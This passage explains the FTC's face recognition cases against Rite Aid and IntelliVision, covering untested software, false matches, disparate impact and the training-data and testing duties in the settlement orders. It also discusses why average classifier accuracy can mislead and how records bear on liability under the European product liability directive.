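The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought two face recognition cases that show how a regulator examines a faulty image classifier. In December 2023, it sued Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that had used software from two outside vendors to spot suspected shoplifters (FTC, 2023). The software compared faces on store cameras with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and alerted employees to matches.

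The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before installing it and did not ask either vendor for test results. Rite Aid's image policy required even lighting and a clear view of the face, but the company regularly added blurred or badly lit pictures to the watchlist. One employee said that the cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight and that many thefts happened at night, when the pictures were worst. The software searched these pictures but was not trained on them, so the case is not an example of a training-data selection error, though it involves a similar failure to check that the pictures suited the conditions of use.

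According to the complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches. In five days, one watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Employees asked shoppers to leave, called the police, and searched an 11-year-old girl. About two thirds of alerts in one eight-month period had no recorded outcome, so Rite Aid could not calculate how often the system was wrong.

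The FTC charged Rite Aid with an unfair practice, so it did not have to prove a violation of discrimination law. It argued that the practice was especially likely to harm Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Alerts also tended to have lower confidence scores in mostly Black or Asian areas. A discrimination claim would need that kind of comparison between groups. A classifier's reliance on snow would not support such a claim unless the snow happened to correlate with a protected characteristic, whereas Amazon's recruiting program marked down the word "women's", which refers directly to one.

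The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores and online for five years. Within 45 days, the company had to delete its face recognition pictures and any models or algorithms derived from them. A company under such an order loses the classifier as well as the data, so a selection error could cost it everything it spent on training.

The order pays more attention to training data than the complaint does. Before Rite Aid uses any other automated biometric surveillance, or returns to face recognition after the ban, it has to assess:

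- where the training data came from and how the developers collected them
- whether the data are materially similar to what the system will meet in use
- whether they represent the people the system will analyze
- whether earlier tests used reliable methods and similar conditions

It must also run its own tests, before installation and at least once a year, under conditions close to actual use. Staff training must cover background images as a factor that can affect accuracy. A toll operator that had followed these rules would probably have found the snow problem.

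In the settlement, Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, the company said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with them, that it had piloted the technology in a limited number of stores, and that it had stopped using it more than three years earlier.

In their contracts with Rite Aid, one vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the other warned that its software could not guarantee correct matches. Those disclaimers did not protect Rite Aid from the FTC, and may have made its failure to test look worse. Under the European directive, a manufacturer could not use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

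### IntelliVision and the missing faces

The second case concerned the vendor's claims about its software, not a customer's use of it. IntelliVision sold face recognition for products such as home security systems. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes claims from IntelliVision's website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and that the company had trained it on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had used pictures of about 100,000 people and created several variants of each picture by computer.

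Variants of existing images can make a network less sensitive to changes in angle or lighting, but they do not increase the number of different people in the training data.

IntelliVision had also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC replied that the company's algorithms were outside the top 100 in National Institute of Standards and Technology tests on one measure, the rate at which a system fails to match two pictures of the same person. Error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. Ferguson (2024) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the software was not among the top 100, but did not mention that the ranking used a single measure.

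To challenge IntelliVision's claims about bias, the FTC only had to allege that the company had no tests to support them. It did not need to show that the software had locked anyone out of a house. The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits the company from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has competent and reliable tests. The company must record the source and number of the test pictures, how many different people they show, how it altered angles or lighting, and any results that contradict its claims. The order contains no fine, and IntelliVision did not admit the allegations. When announcing the settlement, the FTC said that each violation of a final order could bring a penalty of up to $51,744. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the final order to January 2025.

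Both companies settled, so neither case produced a court ruling on whether it is unlawful to train a classifier on badly chosen pictures. The orders bind only those two companies, but others can use them as a guide to what the FTC considers adequate testing.

### Why a high average may not help

A defendant will probably cite its classifier's accuracy first. In the earlier example with graded evidence, the classifier was right on 97% of pictures like its training data, but it missed 45% of trucks on dry road. The injured driver in the braking case doesn't need to dispute the 97% figure. She only has to show that the system was unsafe in a foreseeable situation, and the 45% miss rate is much better evidence of that.

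Average accuracy is especially misleading when the classifier is looking for something rare. In a hypothetical store, cameras check 1,000 shoppers a day, one of whom is on a watchlist, and the software is wrong about 1% of people. Although it is 99% accurate, it flags about ten shoppers who aren't on the watchlist for each one who is, so about ten of every eleven alerts that employees act on are false.

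Good accuracy can still help a defendant if it comes from the right tests. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A developer whose classifier scored 93% in every combination of vehicle and weather, at sites excluded from the training data, could argue that it met reasonable expectations for many uses. That would be a stronger defence than a score of 95% on a random test.

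The most important records in a dispute are those that break down the average accuracy. Counts of training pictures for each vehicle type in each condition show whether the developer could have noticed the skew, and separate results for each site and group show whether the developer checked for it. The operator's log of complaints and corrections shows when the operator learned of the problem, which may decide whether continuing to use the camera was negligent. The purchase contract shows who was responsible for choosing the pictures.

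Such records can also hurt the company that keeps them. A table showing 475 trucks in snow and 25 on dry road, dated a month before the camera went into service, would be strong evidence that the developer had been warned. Destroying the table or refusing to produce it would be worse under the European directive, because the court would presume a defect. A developer that never made the table may have nothing to disclose, since the duty covers only evidence at its disposal. But the lack of records could make the claimant's case so hard to prove that the court applies the presumption for technically complex cases, and the developer would then have no test results to rebut it.

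Under the directive, a victim normally has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to sue generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A developer that deletes its training records when a project closes may have to defend the classifier years later without them.
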